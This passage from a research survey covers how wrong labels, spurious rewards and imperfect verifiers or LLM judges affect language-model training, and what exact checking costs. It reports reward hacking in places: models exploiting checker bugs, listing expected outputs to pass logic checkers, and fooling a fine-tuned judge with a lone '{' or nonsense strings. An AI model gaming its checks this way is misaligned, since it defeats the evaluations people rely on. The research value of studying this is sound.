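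There is some evidence that simpler errors also do harm. *UniSD* (2026) changed the recorded answer to a wrong option in a fraction of the training examples, which lowered accuracy after imitation training by 5.2 points, from 81.1%.

Scores based on final answers can also hide the damage. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audits a medical model before and after it trained on another model's traces. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of faulty reasoning steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding uncertain cases. Most of the experiments that found little harm from wrong labels scored only the final answers.

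### When the teacher is no better than the student

Filtering improves label precision less when the teacher makes few mistakes. Suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 95% of the teacher's answers are right, the check raises precision from 95% to about 98% and discards 13% of the data. If only 60% are right, it raises precision from 60% to 82% and discards 34%. A finding that filtering DeepSeek-R1's answers does not help is therefore weak evidence about filtering the answers of a teacher that makes many more mistakes.

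Toshniwal and colleagues also tested a weak teacher by training Llama-3.1-8B on its own solutions. All of these solutions reached the known correct answer, but the judge and reward model rejected between 44% and 67% of them for faulty reasoning. Training without the rejected solutions gave scores between 28.1% and 30.5%, compared with 29.8% for the full set. The filtered sets were about half the size or less, so better reasoning may have made up for the smaller quantity. With the same questions and the same number of solutions for each, a student trained on the 405-billion-parameter teacher's solutions scored 37.9%, compared with 30.1% for the model trained on its own solutions.

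That experiment had true answers to filter with, and it ran for one round. The wrong-traces experiment was closer to unchecked self-training when Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-4B-Base, but the teacher had already gone through its developer's reasoning training, and this experiment also ran for only one round. In a repeated loop, the student would carry the errors it had copied into the next set of traces, where they would follow a consistent pattern, like the errors that did so much damage in the GSM8K experiment. None of these studies had a model imitate its own unchecked output over several rounds, so their results with wrong answers are not evidence that doing so would be safe.

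## Do wrong labels matter when they set the reward in reinforcement learning?

In 2025, two groups reported that some models trained with RLVR improved almost as much with wrong or random rewards as with correct ones. This is surprising, because an RLVR label sets the reward for a whole response, so wrong labels ought to do more harm than in imitation training.

### Large gains from meaningless rewards

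Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and varied only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows how many points it gained in 300 updates.

| Responses that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Those that matched the true answer | 29.1 |
| Those that matched the untrained model's majority vote | 27.1 |
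| Those that matched a majority vote believed to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those that put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. This rule in GRPO stops pushing a token once its probability has moved too far from its old value, commonly by about 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20% of that value, so the rule limits only its falls. For a token at 5%, the rule limits movement both ways. Random rewards carry no information about the problem, so their effects would be expected to cancel out, but with clipping, many random updates can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

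Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code as it reasons, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which use code less effectively, gained little from such rewards and sometimes got worse. Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

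Other researchers doubt that clipping is the main cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points instead to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for a Llama model, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a fresh test. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, fit this account. True labels had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that such studies start from baselines that are too low, since a better prompt can raise a model's score without training. The mechanism is still disputed, but a Qwen model's gain on an old test is clearly weak evidence that a reward is good.

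Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, kept the true labels but swapped the rewards for a random share of questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With 40% of questions swapped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50%, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B, which gained less even from correct rewards, tolerated errors poorly.

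They also rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", without checking whether its answer was correct. The model's score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

Part of these gains must come from better answer formatting. The untrained model scored about 5% in this experiment but about 42% in Shao and colleagues' tests, so it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn the expected answer format. Counting only the improvement beyond 42%, training with 40% of questions swapped still kept about 30 of the 34 points.

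### How many of the wrong labels were really wrong?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a sample of 20 labels that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record, and in other cases the comparator had failed to match an equivalent answer.

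To clean the whole set, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. They then used an algebra program and a GPT-5 judge to compare the supposedly wrong labels with these lists, revising the judge's instructions until a manual check of 100 labels found no mistakes. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. If GPT-5 Pro wrongly listed an answer as valid, the only effect was to make the dataset slightly smaller.

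They then trained the same Qwen model on these labels. It scored lower than a model trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another set of American competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. As Zhu and Kang raised the share of wrong labels from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

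These figures suggest that the hidden right labels explain only part of the disagreement. If the loss grows evenly as the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 100%, making the last 16% of labels wrong should lower the score by about 1.5 points. The gap between true and wrong labels on MATH-500 was 5.0 points for Shao and colleagues and 9.0 for Zhu and Kang, a difference of 4.0 points. The length of training probably explains some of the rest. Zhu and Kang trained for about 600 updates instead of 300, and their wrong-label model peaked at around update 200 and then declined.

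The wrong labels were answers the model already favoured before training, so it could earn rewards easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its responses became less varied, and its responses to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, against 1,343 for the model trained on correct labels. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

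Labels unrelated to the problem were even worse. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a label that no response matches, but sometimes a response matches by chance. Training then rewards whatever produced that number, with few rewards for correct answers to offset the effect.

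With half the labels wrong, five modified versions of GRPO, some designed for noisy rewards, all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct labels. One of them corrects for errors mathematically, and Zhu and Kang gave it the exact error rate. But its correction assumes that errors are random, whereas these errors reflected the model's own tendencies.

### Mistakes in human-written labels

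Zhu and Kang also studied accidental mistakes in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a human-written query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. During training, the model writes its own query and earns a reward if it returns the same result as the human-written one. The comparison is exact, but if the person who wrote the query misread the question, the model is rewarded for misreading it the same way.

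One researcher proposed corrections to a random sample of 600 questions and another checked them. They corrected 372, or 62%. Five models of 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were then trained on either the original or the corrected version. Those trained on the original scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test. Training went through the 600 questions ten times, and a larger dataset might avoid repeating each faulty query. Still, the result shows that wrong labels can matter outside mathematics, and for models much larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones in the mathematics experiments.

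### Why random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a check accepts right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, and its errors depend on nothing else. A right answer then earns a on average, and a wrong one earns b. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes whatever the two have in common, so the remaining signal is proportional to

$$J = a - b$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts from this that errors slow learning when J is positive, stop it when J is zero, and reverse it when J is negative. If each reward flips with probability ε, then a = 1 − ε and b = ε, so J = 1 − 2ε.

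In the half-empty tank problem, six of the eight responses give the right answer, 3.75, and two give 7.5. The correct advantages, before division by the standard deviation, are +0.25 and −0.75. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the average reward is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, so the group mean is 0.65 on average. The average advantages become +0.15 and −0.45, each 60% of its correct value, which matches the formula.

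The best check for filtering a dataset can therefore differ from the best check for rewarding a model. A strict check that accepts 40% of right answers and no wrong ones gives perfect label precision, but its J is only 0.4. A laxer check that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.75. It would make a worse filter, but as a reward it should train a model faster if its errors are random.

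The formula also explains why Lv and colleagues' training failed at 50%. Swapping all the rewards for a question reverses that question's push on the model. With 40% of questions swapped, the average push is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of full strength, and with 50% it is zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found similar tolerance to noise in programming. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed within about 1 point of the score it reached with error-free rewards at up to 20% noise, and within about 2 points at 30%, although these estimates are uncertain enough that the true losses could be larger.

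But a positive J doesn't guarantee a good final score. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions swapped, even though J is 0.4 at that level. Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments with a fixed amount of training in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

### When errors point the same way

Most real errors aren't random flips. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, ask when other kinds of error would cancel out too. Their answer starts from the fact that GRPO updates a model on a batch of questions at a time. Each question's responses and rewards give a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, and the training step adds these gradients together.

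Because training on every question updates the same parameters, the rest of the batch affects the model's answer to a question far more than the question's own label does. In batches of 64 or 128, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions from one batch whose majority vote was wrong. The full batch update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

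They split the update from noisy labels into two parts:

$$G_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

G_true is the update that correct labels would give. The number β measures shrinkage, the part of that update that goes missing. E_⊥ is misdirection, a push at right angles to the correct update. If R is the length of E_⊥ divided by the length of G_true, then the cosine of the angle between the noisy and correct updates is

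$$\cos(G_{\text{noisy}}, G_{\text{true}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Random flips at a rate ε below one half give an expected update of (1 − 2ε)G_true, so on average they shrink the update but don't change its direction. In a single batch they also shift the direction somewhat, but this error averages out as the batch grows.

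Other errors may not average out. A person who takes 100 steps in random directions ends up about 10 steps from the start, but 100 steps in one direction lead 100 steps away. Error coherence, ρ_e, measures which of these the errors resemble. It is roughly the average cosine between the misdirection from different wrongly labelled questions. For a batch of B questions, a share ε of them with wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues prove that

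$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and ρ_g is the coherence of the correct gradients. If ρ_e is zero, R falls towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, R instead approaches ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), a limit that does not depend on batch size.

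Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, errors and correct gradients are equally large, ρ_g is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage. With unrelated errors, the update points about 13° away from the correct direction in a batch of 256 questions and 4° away in a batch of 2,560. With an error coherence of 0.1, it is 33° off in the smaller batch and 34° off in the larger one.

Wilson and colleagues tested the prediction by applying different rewards to the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Even two updates from correct labels differ if they come from different questions, and the cosine between two such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 across five models. To correct for this, they split the questions into halves and calculated X/√(YZ), where X is the cosine between a noisy update on one half and a correct one on the other, Y is the cosine between two correct updates, and Z is the cosine between two noisy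 ones. The result estimates the cosine between noisy and correct updates for an unlimited number of questions, and it can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Source of the reward errors | Responses with a wrong reward | Estimated cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flips chosen by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips chosen by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
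| Flips chosen by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote as label | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| One random response's answer as label | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Scores from a reward model | – | 0.982 |

The flips by length took rewards away from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest wrong ones. Both changes push the model towards shorter responses on every question. At about 20% errors, random flips left the direction of the update intact, while flips by length turned it by more than 70°. This is an extreme test, since the researchers designed the errors to reinforce one another. The reward model's preferences also recur across questions, but they turned the update by only about 11°.

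### Why wrong votes can give a useful update

Majority votes behaved like random flips in this test. On all five Qwen and Llama models, the estimated cosine between the vote-based and correct updates was between 0.997 and 1.013. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from different questions were no more aligned than the gradients from a purely random reward.

Votes do so little harm partly because a wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong. Suppose the solver answers the tank problem 16 times, giving the wrong answer 7.5 five times, the right answer 3.75 four times, and seven other wrong answers once each. 7.5 wins the vote, so the nine responses giving 7.5 or 3.75 get the wrong reward, but the other seven still correctly get 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

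A cosine of 1 overstates the agreement because the comparison leaves out questions on which all responses deserve the same reward, including those the model never solves. The vote is always wrong on questions the model never solves, and correct labels would give no update on them. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection within a batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the correct update.

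Some of the agreement may also come from the model learning to present its answers in a readable form. At the start of training, only 67% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had an answer that the grading program could read, and the rest earned a reward of 0 whatever the label was. Training on either votes or correct labels would teach the model to finish with a readable answer.

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, once with majority-vote labels and once with correct labels. After 20 steps, its single-response accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority-vote labels and by 26.2 points with correct labels. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels, while it reached 84.5% with correct labels. Training on majority-vote labels mostly made individual responses agree with the model's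 existing majority answers.

Larger batches didn't close the gap. The errors from different training steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, small but clearly above the 0.001 for a random reward, and they built up slightly faster than random steps would. The runs lasted only 26 steps, and Wilson and colleagues measured this build-up over nine of them. Over hundreds of steps, even weakly related errors could add up, which would fit the collapses in long self-training runs.

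They also tested labels stored from the untrained model's votes. At step 20, the stored labels were right on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for fresh votes, but they produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that stored labels kept training stable, so a developer may have to accept slower learning in exchange for stability.

### Why the experiments disagree

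The experiments differ in where the label errors came from, how many labels were correct and how long training lasted. In the table, the shortfall is how many points lower a model scored than one trained with correct labels. The scores are from MATH-500 except in the database row.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | Share wrong | Length of training | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Random swaps | 40% of questions | About 150 updates | 3.8 |
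| Shao and colleagues | The model's own votes | About 84% of labels | 300 updates | 5.0 |
| Zhu and Kang | The same votes, without the right ones | 100% of labels | About 600 updates | 9.0 |
| Zhu and Kang, databases | Human mistakes | 62% of labels | Ten passes | 5.7–12.1 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Fresh votes | About 65% of labels | 20 steps | 2.5 for one response, 7.3 for a vote over 64 |

Random swaps are the mildest kind of error because they are unrelated to what the model tends to do. Zhu and Kang argue that they are also unrealistic, because a rule that compares answers with a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer each time training returns to that question.

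Zhu and Kang's result can be reconciled with that of Wilson and colleagues, even though the wrong labels in both experiments came from majority votes. Unrelated errors can cancel out, but that leaves nothing useful to learn if no labels are right. With votes, about a third of the labels were right, and those all supported sound reasoning. With only wrong labels, the main lesson the questions still had in common was probably to put an answer in a box, which would explain why the model did no better than one rewarded for the box alone. Zhu and Kang also trained on the same problems three times, whereas Wilson and colleagues' short runs used mostly new ones.

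The large gains from random rewards need a different explanation, since a random reward has a J of zero. The gains seem to depend on what a Qwen model had already learned, so they don't show that labels are unimportant for other models or harder problems.

### A biased judge and a buggy program

None of these studies compared a biased judge with a buggy program on the same task, so the following is an inference from their results. Write the reward from an imperfect check as r + d, where r is the correct reward and d is the error: +1 for a false acceptance, −1 for a false rejection and 0 otherwise. Because the update is a weighted sum of the rewards, it splits in the same way:

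$$G(r + d) = G(r) + G(d)$$

The effect of G(d) depends on what triggers the errors. If a check accepts or rejects every response to a question, that question drops out of the training update. If a judge accepts wrong answers that sound confident, each such mistake rewards a confident tone, whatever the question is about. These errors push the model in the same direction, so a larger batch won't remove them.

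Even a low error rate can be a problem when the errors are related. Under the same assumptions as before, suppose a judge is wrong on only 5% of questions, but its errors have a coherence of 0.5. With a batch of 256, the update is about 13° off, as it was with unrelated errors on 30% of questions. With a batch of 2,560, it is 14° off, compared with 4° for the unrelated errors.

The formula applies to programs as well as judges. A deterministic verifier with a bug makes the same mistake whenever the trigger appears, which gives the model a dependable way to earn the reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such consistent errors. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a correct checker to which they added one consistent error at a time.

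Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, but it levelled off at 64.3% when the checker also accepted any response containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". "Certainly" is a harmless opening, but models that learned to use "python" wrote code and made up its output. Random errors and consistent false rejections mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected every answer in English taught the Qwen model to answer in Chinese. Gupta and Joshi also report that the model did not exploit a false acceptance that occurred only half the time, so a bug can do more harm when it is consistent.

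The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first, but worse results.

These results suggest that wrong labels from one faulty generator template are riskier for training, and so more urgent to fix, than the same number of unrelated wrong labels. If the program that answers 66 to the sweets problem mislabels only that question, the harm may be negligible among thousands of other questions. If the same program labels every sharing problem in the dataset, all those labels reward the solver for ignoring the condition that each child gets at least one. A comparator that rejects "15/4" when the label is 3.75 is probably less urgent, because it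 will mainly teach the solver to write decimals.

Models don't learn to exploit every consistent bug. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which weak tests for MBPP let through wrong programs, but the false passes didn't increase over 800 steps and accuracy on other problems didn't fall. In another case, though, models learned to get past a checker for logic puzzles by listing the expected outputs instead of finding the rule behind them. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. To learn an exploit, a model has to produce outputs that trigger the bug often enough for training to reinforce them.

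A developer who fixes a bug in a verifier can recompute every affected reward, whereas changing an LLM judge's instructions may remove one bias and introduce another. With either method, the developer needs to know which responses are mislabelled as well as how many. Grouping those responses by length, format and wording could reveal a consistent error that the overall error rate would not show.

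## What does exact checking cost, and how far can mixed methods extend it?

Someone who knows the subject has to write, test and maintain a deterministic verifier, while an LLM judge needs little more than a prompt. Running the verifier usually costs very little, but a developer pays for every verdict from a judge. Which method is cheaper therefore depends largely on how many items need checking.

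### The price of one correct label

Let g be the cost of generating an item, v the cost of checking it, F the fixed cost of building the verifier, and N the number of items generated. Then

$$\text{cost per correct accepted label} = \frac{g + v + F/N}{\text{yield} \times \text{precision}}$$

The top line is the cost of one candidate, and the bottom line is the share of candidates that enter the dataset with a correct label.

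As an invented example, suppose a verifier costs $20,000 to build and almost nothing to run, while a judge costs nothing to set up and one cent per verdict. If their yield and precision are equal, the two cost the same at two million items, where the $20,000 works out to one cent per item. At 200,000 items, the verifier would cost ten cents per item, ten times as much as the judge.

Few of the datasets described so far reach two million items, but reinforcement learning reaches that number quickly because every response needs a verdict. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a training run with 32,768 responses per update, or 9.8 million over 300 updates. At one cent per response, an LLM judge would cost about $98,000. The judge considered for that project needed web searches at 3.5 cents each, which alone would have cost $344,064.

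Equal precision is unlikely, though. Suppose both checks accept 60% of candidates, and all the labels the program accepts are correct but some of the judge's are wrong. A developer using the judge then has to generate more candidates to get the same number of correct labels, which lowers the break-even point, especially when items are expensive to generate.

| Generation cost per item | Judge's precision 100% | Judge's precision 90% | Judge's precision 80% |
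|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 million items | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |
| 2 cents | 2.0 million items | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 10 cents | 2.0 million items | 0.9 million | 0.5 million |

A low yield raises the break-even point. Suppose the program accepts only 45% of candidates because some of the code fails, while the judge still accepts 60% with 90% precision. If generation costs 2 cents per candidate, the break-even point rises to 4 million items. At 10 cents, the program never breaks even, because each correct label costs 22 cents in generation alone, compared with a total of 20 cents using the judge.

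False acceptances drop out of the formula, because yield times precision equals the share of candidates that are correct multiplied by the rate at which the check accepts correct ones. The formula therefore counts a wrong label as useless but harmless, and accepting everything always comes out cheapest. A developer has to set a minimum precision first, then compare the costs of the checks that meet it.

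### What developers report paying

Language models have made verifiers much cheaper to write. *AutoGym* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks for AI agents, each with its own verifier, for $2 to $8 per task. The paper estimates that having an expert write one would cost $500 to $1,000. That estimate looks high, since it assumes at most an hour and a half of work per task, which implies a rate of at least $333 an hour. Even at a tenth of that price, the expert would cost several times as much as the model.

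*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports a total cost of $302.12 for 1,118 simulated apps with built-in checks, or about 27 cents each. Only 82.65% passed the system's own tests, and the developers kept the last version of the others, so nearly 200 may be faulty. People who work on such environments told the research organisation Epoch AI that coordination and quality control are the hard parts of producing more of them. They also worried about models finding ways to fool the graders.

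Reusing environments spreads the work of building them across even more tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines new environments with existing ones, and produced 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments. Building the environments took about 206 million tokens, or roughly 4,000 per candidate, not counting the work of writing and checking the tasks.

Running a verifier isn't always cheap either. For tasks in which an agent operates a computer, *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports that each verified item occupied two virtual machines for about 45 minutes, at a cost of 32 cents, around three times the cost of the language model's work on the item.

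Checking even ordinary code needs special infrastructure at scale. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from the company Prime Intellect, describes running up to 15 tests on each program in more than 4,000 sandboxes (isolated environments for untrusted code) at once. With standard software for managing the sandboxes, a command that should have taken milliseconds could take 2.5 seconds, so the team built its own system. When a sandbox fails, the team leaves the response out of training, which avoids marking correct programs wrong because of infrastructure faults.

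### Questions that programs leave out

*RLVE* (2025) presents 400 verifiable environments, including multiplication, sorting and shortest paths, but each covers only one kind of problem. Even where a suitable method exists, the code may not run. More than half of Loong's Evol-Instruct programs in logic failed this way.

A less visible loss occurs before any code runs, because developers choose questions that suit the checker. The yield can then look excellent because nobody writes the unsuitable questions. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted R-Zero to olympiad physics to compare it with other training methods. They instructed the setter to write only questions with a single number, formula or equation as the answer, and to avoid units, proofs and plots. These rules make grading easier, but they exclude much of what physicists do. A setter could still ask when a tank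 is half empty, but not why water flows more slowly from a hole in the tank as the level falls.

This selection also affects comparisons between rules and judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares models trained with rewards from each. It reports little difference when most answers were numbers, but large differences when they were more complex mathematical objects. An experiment in which rules were sufficient may therefore have used only questions that suit rules.

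Some questions have no general checking procedure. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Nor can any program always decide whether two formulas containing functions such as sine and the absolute value are equal. Practical verifiers handle restricted cases or stop without an answer after a time limit. A proof checker avoids part of the problem because it only has to check a supplied proof. Other questions, such as whether a historical explanation is convincing, have no formal definition that a program could execute, so a person or an LLM judge has to decide.

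### Checkers that a model writes once

One way to extend exact checking is to have a language model write the verifier, have people audit it, and then leave it unchanged. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) did this for false mathematical statements in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They started with 6,748 undergraduate theorems and removed one condition at a time, which often makes a theorem false.

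In one of their theorems, √a + √b satisfies no equation of degree lower than four with coefficients in the starting number system, provided that a, b and ab are not squares. Without the condition on a, the solver can choose a = 1 and b = 2, since 1 + √2 satisfies the quadratic x² − 2x − 1 = 0. The solver gives its counterexample as one line of Python, and a verifier written for that statement tests whether the remaining conditions hold and the conclusion fails.

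Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the verifiers. It also had to decide whether each altered statement made sense and propose a counterexample. The researchers obtained 12,376 verifiers from 18,262 candidates and kept 4,707, or 26% of the candidates. A check took a median of 132 milliseconds on the test problems.

A mathematically trained team member then judged 177 answers from trained models and agreed with the verifier on 97.7% of them. Of the 101 accepted answers, 99 were valid, and of the 76 rejected, 74 were invalid. The team audited these decisions instead of the code because many verifiers use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the answers models actually give. They traced none of the four disagreements to a faulty verifier, yet one accepted answer didn't contradict the conclusion, an error the verifier should have caught.

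Zouak and colleagues argue that this approach is better than a judge when a program can decide the question. A judge may make a new mistake with every verdict, whereas a language model cannot influence a frozen program after it is finished, so people can audit the program once. The argument is sound, but this audit covered only a small part of the collection. The 177 audited answers all came from the 201 test problems, for which Gemini's own counterexample had passed the verifier. About half of the full collection, 2,318 problems used in training, had no such counterexample, and some of those statements may be true.

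Training with these verifiers raised the share of test statements that Qwen3-4B could disprove from 30% to an average of 49%. But a checker's limits can also affect what a model learns. These verifiers can confirm a counterexample but not a theorem, so every training statement was meant to be false. After imitation training on this data, the share of true theorems the model recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. Later reinforcement learning raised that share to 66% when it rewarded contradicting the conclusion and gave no partial credit for meeting the other conditions. The increase apparently came from the model learning to give no counterexample when it was unsure.

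Pezeshkpour and Hruschka address cases where nobody can state the checking rule in advance. Their system, AutoPyVerifier, starts with model outputs already labelled as right or wrong. A language model proposes a few short Python functions, then revises them using examples that they wrongly accept or reject. After 20 rounds, the system chooses the set of one to six functions that best reproduces the labels.

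On a test of whether models call software functions correctly, this raised the F1 score of GPT-5.4's checks from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100. F1 combines precision with the share of correct outputs accepted. But the higher score comes from the same labelled examples that guided the search. When the researchers applied the unchanged checks to another model's outputs, the score fell to 49.7. Some other sets of checks transferred much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's instruction-following checks scored 81.5 on the first model's outputs and 79.5 on the second's.

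These functions are deterministic but far from exact. A language model also extracts the values they test, such as the final answer or a list of equations, so each verdict depends partly on that model.

### Running code to weight a vote

Code can also improve a majority vote without replacing it. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train models on test questions whose answers were hidden. The solver answers each question up to 64 times. A second model turns each trace into a short Python program, and the response counts as verified if the program's output matches its answer. The label is then

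$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where a_i is the answer in response i, and N is here the number of responses. The weight w_i is ω for a verified response and 1 for any other. The researchers mostly used ω = 5.

Suppose six of ten responses to the half-empty tank problem give 7.5 and four give the correct answer, 3.75. An ordinary vote chooses 7.5. If each verified response counts five times as much as an unverified one, and code verifies one response that gives 7.5 and two that give 3.75, the correct answer wins by 12 to 10. But if the second model also overlooks the word "half", its programs may verify all six wrong responses and none of the right ones, and the wrong answer then wins by 30 to 4.

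Training on weighted votes gave a higher score than training on ordinary votes in all 15 combinations of model and test. The largest improvement was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain is about 1.5 more problems solved on average. On MATH-500, the same model scored 74.6% instead of 73.0%.

Running the code accounted for half of the AIME improvement. The score was 18.3% when the second model checked the traces without running code, and only 16.7% when the solver checked its own traces with code. For two other solvers, self-checking worked almost as well as using a separate model.

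The checks were only 73–75% accurate, so Liao and colleagues keep unverified responses but give verified ones extra votes. Discarding the unverified responses worked less well. When the smallest model, which could barely write code, did the checking, the labels were less stable than those from ordinary voting.

Running each program took about 49 milliseconds, and running them all took less than 1% of training time, but writing them used many more tokens. With 64 responses per question, the method needed 61% more tokens than ordinary voting. With 16 responses, it used 60% fewer tokens than voting with 64 and still scored 20.0% on AIME. For questions that code can check, checking a few responses can be a better use of tokens than collecting more votes.

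### Rules first, then a judge

When the label is already known, a developer can check answers with a rule-based comparator first and send those it can't match to an LLM judge. The pipeline in *INTELLECT-3* does this for 21,200 mathematics problems. Math-Verify compares each response with the label, and CompassVerifier-7B rechecks every answer that Math-Verify marks wrong. The team added the second step because the rules rejected too many correct answers. CompassVerifier-7B was right on 79.4% of the difficult mathematics comparisons collected by Liu and colleagues.

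Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested adding a small LLM judge to rule-based checking. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. Sending the rejected answers to the judge raised the acceptance rate for correct answers by about 3 percentage points, and overall precision stayed above 98%.

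Training Qwen2.5-7B with rules alone raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 41.0 to 55.0. Adding the judge raised it to 57.3 but made training take 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the judge's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

The solver did learn to exploit the same small judge after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it to recognise correct answers. After about 450 training updates, the solver was getting past the fine-tuned judge with a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of nonsense. The best average score was 55.6, barely above the score with rules alone.

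Another fine-tuned judge, xVerify-3B, showed no sign of this problem. It gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, so a response has less chance to mislead it. By contrast, the Meta and Yale team found that judges that reasoned worked better on open-ended requests, but deciding whether two answers match usually takes less thought than judging the quality of a response.

The method is riskier when the rules reject most answers, because the judge then sees mostly wrong ones. Chen and colleagues applied it to 6,720 answers to physics olympiad questions. The rules accepted 739. The other 5,981 (89%) went to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which accepted 1,753 of them, or 70% of all accepted answers.

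They treat all of the judge's acceptances as correct. If it instead accepted 5% of the wrong answers it saw and made no other mistakes, about 220 of its acceptances would be wrong and overall precision would fall to 91%. They use the judge only for final scores and keep it out of the training reward, so the solver can't learn to exploit it.

A developer could also give the comparator a third verdict, for answers it can't parse, and send only those answers to the judge. If the label is 3.75, for example, a rule could safely reject 7.5 but leave "three minutes and forty-five seconds" to the judge. This would reduce judge calls and prevent a lenient judge from overturning a clear rejection.

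The judge can also score answers instead of only accepting or rejecting them. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a reward based mainly on whether an answer passes the rules, with a model's scores adding finer distinctions. In its examples, OpenAI's o3 recognised equivalent answers that the rules missed, but it also accepted an answer that gave only part of the required set, which shows why the reward still depends mainly on the rules.

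### How many labels to check by hand

All these methods leave some errors, and the simplest way to estimate how many is to have people check a random sample of accepted labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no wrong ones is

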